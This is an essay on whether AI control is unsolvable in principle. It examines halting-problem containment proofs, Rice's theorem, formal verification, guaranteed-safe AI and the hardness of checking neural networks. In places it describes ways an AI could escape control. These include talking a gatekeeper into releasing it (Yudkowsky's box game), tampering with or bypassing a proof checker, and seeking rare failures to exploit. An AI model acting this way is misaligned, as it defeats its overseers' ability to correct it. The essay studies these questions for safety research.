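# Whether being unsolvable in principle sets existential AI risk apart from ordinary engineering and legal problems

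## The argument, and what "unsolvable in principle" can mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually, as Vold and Harris (2021) recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* AI also causes or may cause other harms, including discriminatory decisions, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and the spread of false information. Some writers treat existential risk as a larger and less certain harm of the same kind. Others hold that it differs in kind, because engineering, law and international agreement can deal with the ordinary harms, while the danger of losing control of a far more intelligent machine may have no solution, however much time,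 money or skill people spend on it.

If the problem has no solution, money spent on making such machines safe is largely wasted, and the sensible course is not to build them. But calling the problem hopeless when it does have a solution could discourage the work needed to find it.

### Terms

Most definitions of existential risk cover more than extinction. Vold and Harris report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which classifies disasters by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly they affect them). An existential disaster is extreme in both. It affects all or nearly all future generations, and it either kills them or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. A terrible pandemic from which humanity recovers is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

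A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans in practically all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is a narrow AI.

Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend or value. Control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop it. Either can exist without the other, since a securely confined AI might have hostile aims and an AI with excellent aims might ignore its instructions. Usage varies, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates a narrow "control problem", how humans stay in control of a superintelligent system, from a wide one, how to make sure that the system turns out well by human standards. Corrigibility, which lies between alignment and control, is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to manipulate its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*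 (2026), which takes the idea from Soares and colleagues, adds that a corrigible agent cooperates even though it has incentives to resist.

### The contrast

In *Navigating the Nuances* (2023), an essay for general readers, Mario Brcic, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb, contrasts social risks with existential ones. He defines social risks as those in which some groups benefit at the expense of others, and lists discrimination, economic inequality, job displacement and manipulation of information. He considers these threats imminent and nearly inevitable, but they imply some human control, so societies can adopt measures that lead to fairer outcomes. No one is meant to benefit from existential risks, and whether humanity escapes them depends heavily on luck. Brcic considers them less probable and more distant than social risks, but "a strictly harder problem due to our lack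 of control".

Brcic argues that agency, the ability to form goals and pursue them, sets AI apart from an asteroid. Water almost never gets into a person's mouth by chance, but people drink all day because they reach for the glass. A capable agent can likewise make an unlikely event more probable, unless the event's probability is exactly zero. This doesn't apply to all AI systems. In an earlier post, *AI and Existential Risk*, Brcic held that systems like ChatGPT pose risks of bias and lost privacy but no existential ones.

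Brcic's essay claims only that the problem is "harder", while Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argues that it is unsolvable. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) observes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not of an unsolvable type before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable "even in principle". He concludes that it is not solvable, because people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and where extinction is at stake anything less than complete safety is not enough. This conclusion is much stronger than the observation that no proof exists. The lack of a proof that a problem is solvable leaves its status open, and engineers have often succeeded without such a proof, as the Wright brothers did with powered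 flight.

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) takes the most extreme position, that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, is at the cautious end, calling the control problem "a distinct and possibly intractable challenge".

Pieced together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI outside human control could cause an existential catastrophe.
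2. Avoiding that catastrophe requires a method that keeps superintelligent AI under human control without ever failing.
3. No such method can exist, whatever time, money or skill people spend on finding it.
4. Harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs do have solutions, through engineering, law or international agreement.
5. A risk with no solution even in principle differs in kind from a harm that has one.
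6. Therefore the existential risk from AI differs in kind from ordinary harms.

Premise 1 has had the most careful defence, which Vold and Harris reconstruct step by step. People could build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over humans, and they may be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so its goals may conflict with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain subgoals, some of which are likely to harm human interests. The conclusion is that people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Someone can accept every step and still reject premise 3, because people may also be able to build such a system well.

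The argument depends mainly on premise 3, and much of the support for that premise comes from analogy and experience. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, premise by premise. In Yampolskiy's case, they found an analogy between permanent control and a perpetual motion machine, and a claim that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. They also had to supply a premise he left unstated, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. This premise is a strong generalisation from the history of software rather than a theorem.

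The same study compares Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how soon more capable AI will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found that arguments about AI and employment are also mainly about forecasts and causes. This evidence about how people argue cannot show who is right, but one might have expected them to argue differently about existential risk if it were a different kind of problem.

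Yampolskiy is less committed to premise 5 than one would expect. When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked him whether controlling AI is a fundamentally new problem or an extreme version of an old one, he said it is an extreme version. He said that nobody has ever produced a perfectly safe human being either, but a group can restrain an individual because people are roughly equal in power, and a superintelligence would end that equality.

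### Senses of "unsolvable"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to work on the control of advanced AI, noticed that people use the word "impossible" in two ways. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, it can mean "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had always used it in the second sense. Yampolskiy aims at the first, though in his abstract he promises "arguments as well as supporting evidence from multiple domains", which is less than a proof from axioms.

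*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts impossibility proofs into five types by the mechanism that produces them: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. For weighing the argument above, it helps to group indistinguishability and induction together as failures of evidence, and to add a category for problems that nobody has yet solved but that no theorem proves unsolvable.

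**Logical impossibility and undecidability.** Nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. This follows from the axioms of geometry, so more skill would not help. But some angles can be trisected with those tools, including a right angle, because a 30-degree angle is easy to construct. Lipton (2009) also points out in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* that making two marks on the ruler is enough to solve the general problem.

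For computers, the relevant sense of "unsolvable in principle" is undecidability. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, although the answer is obvious for some programs, such as one that prints a word and ends. Even when a question is undecidable, there can be tests that err in only one direction. A sound safety check never passes an unsafe system, but it may reject safe ones. A complete check never rejects a safe system, but it may pass unsafe ones.

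**Computational intractability.** A problem is computationally intractable when an algorithm can solve it, but solving the hardest instances takes an infeasible amount of computing. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checks a billion of them a second needs almost two years. With 30 towns it needs roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Nobody knows a method that avoids such growth in every case. Mathematicians have nevertheless found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points, because the instances people meet in practice may be unlike the hardest ones. Strictly, an intractable problem is solvable in principle but lacks a feasible method that works every time.

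Some problems cannot be solved for **lack of evidence**. A customer who knows only that two items cost ten pounds together cannot work out the price of each. A hundred copies of the same receipt would not help, but an itemised bill would. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a result of this type about human wishes. Behaviour alone does not reveal what an agent wants, because many combinations of preferences and planning fit the same behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. An observer needs assumptions from outside the game to tell which is true.

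A problem can be unsolvable in principle because its requirements conflict. Suppose three friends rank three restaurants. The first prefers Thai to Indian to Greek, the second Indian to Greek to Thai, and the third Greek to Thai to Indian. Two of the three prefer Thai to Indian, two prefer Indian to Greek, and two prefer Greek to Thai, so no ranking can respect every majority. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting extends the difficulty to every method of combining rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions. The friends can still choose a restaurant if they give up one requirement, perhaps by letting somebody decide, and the real argument is over which requirement to give up. Ordinary problems can be impossible in the same way, including defining fairness for decisions about people, so premise 4 is less secure than it looks.

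**Unsolved by known methods, or in the time left.** In his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky described a game in which he played an AI confined to a text channel and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Onlookers thought this impossible, since the gatekeeper only had to keep typing "no", but Yudkowsky won three games out of five. The essay calls building a "Friendly AI", one that reliably acts for human good, "impossible" in this loose sense, but "not truly impossible". In another passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable but that no one will solve it in time. The result could be just as bad for the people living through it, but the danger would then depend on deadlines and effort, as many ordinary dangers do.

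These senses often share one name. Yao's "contradiction" rests on five proofs, which are of several types by Yao's own descriptions. One is that verifying safety is computationally intractable. Another concerns evidence, because training would need abundant examples of disasters that are by definition rare. A third is about conflicting requirements, in that the changes that make an AI more capable generally work against those that make it safe. Even if all of these are right, an intractability result cannot establish a logical contradiction, since an intractable problem has solutions.

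People who set charitable priorities use "tractability" in a separate sense, to mean how much progress an extra unit of money or work would bring. It is one of three criteria, with importance and neglectedness, in a framework for rating causes that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013, according to the forum entry *ITN framework*. A problem that nobody can ever solve completely may score well on tractability in this sense, as crime and disease do, and a solvable problem may score badly if the solution is far off.

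### Guarantees and outcomes

Most impossibility results about AI safety concern guarantees. If no test can correctly sort every possible AI system into safe and unsafe, it does not follow that every AI system is unsafe. No surgeon can guarantee that a patient will survive an operation, yet most patients do. An AI that nobody can certify may or may not behave well for as long as it runs, and a proof that certification is impossible does not establish how likely either outcome is.

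Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that 100% guarantees of safety are impossible, because deduction has limits and nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, but that probabilistic guarantees "are attainable". They ask how much is enough and leave the question open. A year later Yampolskiy answered that where existential harm is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

That severity has some merit. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but warns that rare failures add up. If each use of a system carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Brcic's point about agency adds to the concern, because an AI with hostile aims would look for a rare failure rather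 than wait for one to occur by chance.

Neither consideration shows that disaster is certain without a guarantee. The 63% is the chance of at least one failure, and people notice and repair most failures of most systems. The search for weak points assumes an AI that already has a goal its makers do not share, and Brcic allows that a very capable AI whose aims fit human preferences could leave people unharmed or better off. The two considerations do show that the safety of a powerful, widely used system should be judged by the total chance of an irrecoverable failure, rather than by the chance of failure per use.

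### Three questions for any impossibility result

How much an impossibility result contributes to the argument depends on its reach, and three questions bring that out.

A proof that no method can control every possible AI system does not show that the systems people choose to build are uncontrollable. Similarly, no compass-and-straightedge method can trisect every angle, but right angles can be trisected. Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. Programmers can specify exactly what it must and must not do, then prove mathematically that it meets the specification, which is called formal verification. Großmann likewise notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expects "natural limits" on which systems could be controllable in principle,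 given the speed, expertise and reliability of the human operators, which implies that systems within those limits could be controlled. Yampolskiy replies that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. That may be so, but it is a forecast about what people will build, and the impossibility results do not prove it.

*Does it rule out an acceptable level of risk, or only perfect safety?* People fly in aircraft and live near dams even though neither is perfectly safe. An existential risk calls for a far stricter standard, and reasonable people will disagree about how strict. But if the standard allows any risk at all, whether AI meets it depends on how large the risk is, and a proof that the risk cannot be exactly zero does not establish that.

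*Does it close every way of avoiding the harm?* In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, Brcic relays a warning from Lipton that when a proof rules out one type of method, researchers should look hard at other types and question whether that type really includes every approach. The harm here is catastrophe, and controlling a superintelligence is only one way to avoid it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* reduces the case for doom to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do they will destroy humanity, and classifies the ways humanity might survive. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the first fails if nobody builds such systems. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how people can stay in control *while benefiting* from a superior intelligence, so doing without one does not count as a solution. But he also wants a permanent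 ban on general superintelligence, with narrow AI tools in its place, so he too rejects premise 2 as it stands. Whether governments could agree on such a ban and enforce it is a question about politics and inspection, which theorems about computer programs cannot settle.

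## Deciding whether any program will do harm

The clearest mathematical support for premise 3, that no method can keep a superintelligent AI under control, comes from the theory of what computers can work out. In the 2016 preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no single program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will harm people. They concluded that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their short proof rests on a much older result about whether programs ever finish running.

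### The halting problem

Whether a program will ever stop is obvious in some cases and very hard to tell in others. Suppose a program searches through all positive whole numbers for a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stops if it finds one. It will never stop, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this, because it is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program settles the question only if it finishes, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow or might never stop.

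Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the problem for every case. The usual proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a checker that always finishes and always correctly reports whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could build this checker into a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following.

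1. It uses the checker to find out whether P would halt if P's input were P's own text.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it loops forever if the checker reports that it halts, and halts if the checker reports that it loops forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

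The program that defeats a checker depends on the checker. A second checker might handle Contrary correctly, but a different program would defeat that checker. The proof therefore shows that every checker fails on at least one program, without identifying any program that every checker must fail on.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They want a harm detector that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans. A controller would then block R if the detector reported harm and let it run otherwise. They also make a large assumption in the optimist's favor, that someone has already defined in exact code what the controller must prevent.

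They show that the detector can't exist by showing that anyone who had it could also solve the halting problem. This is called reducing the halting problem to the detection problem.

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, once T has finished, carries out some action that harms people.
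3. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T never finishes, HaltHarm never reaches it. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm detector, without running it. If the detector reports harm, T halts. If it reports no harm, T runs forever.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing and Church proved impossible. So there is no such detector.

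These steps don't depend on what the harmful action is, and a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 generalizes the result. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless every program has it or none does. The proof again tests whether T halts by building a program that first runs T and then behaves like some program known to have the property. Rice's theorem covers whether a program ever ignores a stop command and, in an example from Alfonseca and colleagues, whether a password checker accepts only one password.

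This generality weakens the case for using the theorem to set existential risk apart. The proof works just as well if the harmful action in step 2 is refusing a loan because of the applicant's race. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever discriminate, lose a file or overcharge a customer. If undecidability made a risk different in kind, the same would be true of nearly every fault in ordinary software.

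Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program's text contains any loops or any procedures that call themselves, and a program with neither always finishes. So developers can sometimes guarantee a behaviour they cannot test for in general by accepting only programs written in a form that ensures it.

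### What the theorem rules out

Yampolskiy relies on results of this kind but notes that they concern one procedure for all programs. The journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) is more explicit about this than the preprint. The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says this of "total containment". The journal version adds that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from predicting whether a particular program will halt, and that in the best case people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

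An example in the same paper shows that people can solve a particular case of a problem that is undecidable in general. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules, and its number of states measures the size of the table. The busy beaver for a given number of states is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states, and Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the answer was unknown even for five. The record holder, found in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines were still running, and nobody had proved that they would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. Confirming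 it took 35 years, even though these machines are far simpler than any AI.

The step from "any program" to "a superintelligence" is weaker than the rest of the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can carry out any computation and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms humans. They infer that nobody can compute whether it will do harm. But a machine can be able to run any computation without being able to follow each one with a harmful act. A web browser runs whatever program a page contains, but unless the browser has a bug, that program can't erase the user's disk, because the browser gives it no instruction for doing so. Whether a superintelligence could use harmful instructions depends on how people connect it to the world, and on whether it could persuade people to lift its limits or break through them itself. Those are serious worries,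 but computability theory can't tell us how likely they are or how to prevent them.

Their controller also has to let a program run *if and only if* it is harmless, and the theorem depends on both halves of that condition. The task becomes possible if the controller may reject some harmless programs. A check that rejects everything is sound but useless. Other sound checks are more useful. The Linux operating system, for example, lets users load small programs into its core, but first a verifier tries to establish that each program will finish and will touch only the memory it is allowed to use. If the verifier cannot establish this, Linux refuses the program, even if it is harmless. Programmers put up with this and rewrite their code until it passes. The verifier is designed to be sound, but it has had bugs, so it is not perfectly sound in practice.

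A sound check also changes what the "positive error rate" means, because the only errors that undecidability forces on such a check are refusals of safe programs. These refusals make the check less useful, but they don't kill anyone. The main question is how much usefulness is lost, since a check might reject every system capable enough to be worth having.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that practical safety does not need a general guarantee. They point out that people use phones every day, although nobody has proved that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They think it "not obvious" that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about superintelligence and not on the theorem, which applies equally to phones.

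### Building only machines that halt

One response to the difficulty of judging arbitrary programs is to avoid building them. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI, and argue that developers should build it into the design instead of testing for it afterwards. They start with a finite set of components that have been proved safe, and ways of combining them that have been proved to preserve safety. Anything built from this set is then safe, so nobody has to examine each of the infinitely many systems it can generate.

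Their main example of a property to preserve is halting. Most neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, push an input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. Each layer always finishes, so a network of 100 layers does too. If a system is certain to halt and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and inspect every output. This makes the question decidable, but the check is far from practical. A text of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2³²⁰ or about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

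Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs. A second program, the judge, checks each output before release, and if an output fails the check, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. Developers then have to run the judge every time, but they don't need to verify the network itself. Filtering is not automatically enough when the network runs in a loop and keeps acting on the results of its earlier actions, as AI agents do. Such a loop may never end, and a judge that checks single outputs might miss a harmful sequence of them. For this case, they propose a counter or similar device that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

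The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Halting does resolve the undecidability for systems with inputs of limited length, but it does not make a system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A program can do something terrible in its first second and then stop. The filter is also no more reliable than its judge, which they assume is available. Anyone who could build a judge that can tell from a chemical formula, or a page of computer code, whether its release would eventually hurt someone would already have solved most of the problem.

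### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty. His first argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Such a structure can be a grid that records a computer's memory at each moment of a run. A program that halts fills some finite grid, but nobody knows in advance how large. Asking whether *any* finite grid records a complete run of a program is therefore the same as asking whether the program halts, so the halting problem returns even though every grid is finite.

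The theorem is correct, but it concerns all finite sizes at once. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite system. It is also decidable for all systems up to a fixed size, because there are only finitely many of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore no longer applies once we set a size limit, even one generous enough to include every computer that could fit on Earth. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computing required. Gumbau Mezquita compares the task to chess, which is solvable in theory because it has finitely many positions, but has too many to search (roughly 10⁴⁴). He also proves that checking a fixed finite system is intractable in the worst case, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. This obstacle is far more relevant to real machines than undecidability, but because the proof concerns the worst case, it may not apply to systems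 that engineers design to be checkable.

His second argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad rather than narrow abilities, might rewrite its own program. Suppose a rule turns each version of the system into the next, and the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for many such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. He again uses Rice's theorem, this time applying it to the property "keeps its status after rewriting". He concludes that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be, so only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

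The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. There, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the rewriting leaves a program that can answer at most one input. So if the current version is known to be safe, the next version is certainly unsafe. The undecidability came entirely from not knowing whether the current version was safe. The conclusion does follow under other rewriting rules. For example, "safe" could mean that a program answers question 1 correctly, and each new version could answer question 1 the way the old version answered question 2. Knowing that the old version was right about question 1 then doesn't help, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide in every case whether the new version is safe. So the conclusion holds for some kinds of self-modification, but not for all those that the theorem covers.

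His contrast between general and narrow AI also depends partly on his definition of a general system as one that can keep rewriting itself without restriction. An AI that surpassed every living scientist but ran on a fixed program would be narrow in this sense, and most people who worry about superintelligence would not find that reassuring or even relevant.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, which would require a system to prove each change safe before making it. The system must attach a formal proof to each proposed change, and a simple checker examines the proof. He objects that the system would have to wait for each verdict and could not make a safe change if its proof was too complex. He also holds that certifying each change separately never certifies that the system will stay safe.

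That last claim seems too strong. Suppose that the first version has a proof of safety, and that a checker outside the system's reach lets a new version run only if it comes with a valid proof that it is also safe. Then, by induction, every version that runs is safe. This doesn't require an algorithm that can predict the effect of every possible change, because the checker can refuse a change without knowing whether it is dangerous and leave the old version running. Undecidability guarantees that the checker will refuse some safe improvements, but it doesn't make the checker accept an unsafe one.

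Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI able to supervise a general AI must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids this problem because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if AI models writing proofs "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The checker can be a small program that people have verified separately, and it doesn't need to be as capable as the AI that wrote the proof.

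The arrangement has weaknesses. The AI must be unable to tamper with the checker or bypass it, which is more a problem of security than of logic. It also must not replace the checker with one of its own design, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A developer who accepts the restriction may fall behind one who does not. Someone must also define "safe" before anyone can prove safety.

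### Proofs about chosen programs

Formal verification can prove that selected programs meet their specifications, though no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do), whose makers proved that its code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

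Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification as a way of containing superintelligence, partly because developers would write such a system in a language that can express any computation. C is such a language, apart from the memory limits of real machines, but seL4 is written in C and has been formally verified. People can write verifiable programs in a language that also allows unverifiable ones. Their more serious reason is that a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input.

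For a long time the main practical objection was cost, but that objection has weakened considerably. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

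The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes for 239 of the entry points where the tests feed data into the libraries. For those inputs, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are far more such inputs than the 2³²⁰ that already made exhaustive checking hopeless, but the proofs reason about them all together.

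The most important limit on these results has little to do with computability. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, so the proof no longer applies if the real hardware departs from the model. A library that never crashes may also return wrong answers, because the proof covers only crashes. Formally verified systems can therefore still have bugs, as Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technique, observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say they think that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions.

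That bottleneck is severe for superintelligence. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". His examples include rules such as "at most one traffic light is ever green", which a computer can evaluate from the state of the lights. A computer can evaluate "never writes outside its own memory" in a similar way, but not "never harms anyone", because harm happens outside the computer. The same sentence about the dose of a drug may save one patient and kill another, and nothing in the sentence distinguishes the two cases. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed this difficulty away at the start of their proof, as Melo and colleagues did with their judge. Nobody has an exact definition of harm, though neither paper proves that one is impossible.

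The programs also differ in how they are made. seL4's developers wrote a small kernel with verification in mind. Nobody writes a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from training. Checking even simple properties of a neural network can be computationally intractable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, sets out the most ambitious plan for applying formal methods to advanced AI. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. When the verifier can't establish this with certainty, it can instead give an upper limit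 on the probability of an unacceptable effect.

For an AI that controls the valves in a water treatment plant, the world model would consist of equations for flow, pressure and chemical concentration. The specification would require the chlorine level to stay within certain limits, and the verifier would have to show that no sequence of valve settings the AI might choose takes the level outside them. This doesn't require a general definition of harm or a way to decide anything about arbitrary programs, so neither the containment theorem nor Rice's theorem rules it out.

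The obvious objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a pipe has corroded in a way the equations leave out, the water may be unsafe even though the proof is valid. No further proof can fix this, because people have to observe the world to find out whether a model matches it.

Supporters can answer that a world model need not be exact. It can give a range instead of a single value, so that the proof covers pipes in any condition from new to badly worn. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. Engineers already use models in much this way when they design bridges. This answer is convincing for a water plant but much less so for a superintelligence that acts freely in the world, because the model would then have to cover how people, markets and governments react to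 unprecedented events. Almost no action could be proved safe if the ranges were wide enough to cover those reactions, while narrower ranges would leave errors that a system pursuing its own goals could exploit. The proposal therefore looks most promising for powerful AI confined to well-understood tasks. How many tasks qualify depends on how well people can model the world, which neither Turing's proof nor Rice's can settle.

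## Certifying that a trained AI model is safe

The most advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, so a developer who wants to certify one has to examine what the training produced. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a check for alignment can have any two of three properties, soundness, completeness and speed, but never all three. A sound check never passes a misaligned system, and a complete check never rejects an aligned one. In complexity theory, a check is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For example, a check that takes eight times as long when the network doubles in size is fast, but one that takes twice as long for every unit added is not.

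One argument for this claim concerns how much computing a check needs, and the other concerns how little a finite number of tests can reveal. Both assume that alignment has an exact mathematical definition, but nobody has produced one.

### The computing a check needs

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which training adjusts, and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs the total; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. But a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of on and off.

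In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, given a standard assumption, no method avoids this growth in every case. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes a network break a simple rule, such as "the output stays below 0.5". A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check once found, but a fast method that always finds one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has managed to find a fast method. The assumption is that no such method exists, and nearly all computer scientists share it.

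The proof works because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that adds them and subtracts 1 outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical "and". The expression 1 − x gives "not". A network can therefore imitate any logical formula, with some extra units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. Checking whether its output can ever reach 1 means checking whether any combination of true and false values makes the formula true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

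This result concerns the worst case, in which a network encodes a very hard logical puzzle. Networks that people train for a purpose may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues also presented a checking method, Reluplex, and used it to prove safety properties of 300-unit networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. The method worked despite the 2³⁰⁰ patterns because it rules out huge numbers of them at once.

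Developers can also build networks that are easy to check. If they allow only weights of zero or more, raising an input can never lower the output, so the output is highest when every input is at its upper limit. A single calculation at that point shows whether the output can ever exceed a given value, even if the network has a billion units. However, such a network cannot represent a drug that helps in small doses and harms in large ones. Large language models have no such restriction on their weights, and they are far bigger than any network Reluplex could handle. It is an open question whether a network can be as capable as a large language model and still be easy to check, and a theorem about the worst case does not settle it.

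Agarwal also applies Rice's theorem to networks that can run any program, but grants that the theorem doesn't strictly cover today's language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For these models, the argument depends on NP-completeness. NP-completeness, like undecidability, applies equally to ordinary faults, so it cannot set existential risk apart.

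### What a finite number of tests can miss

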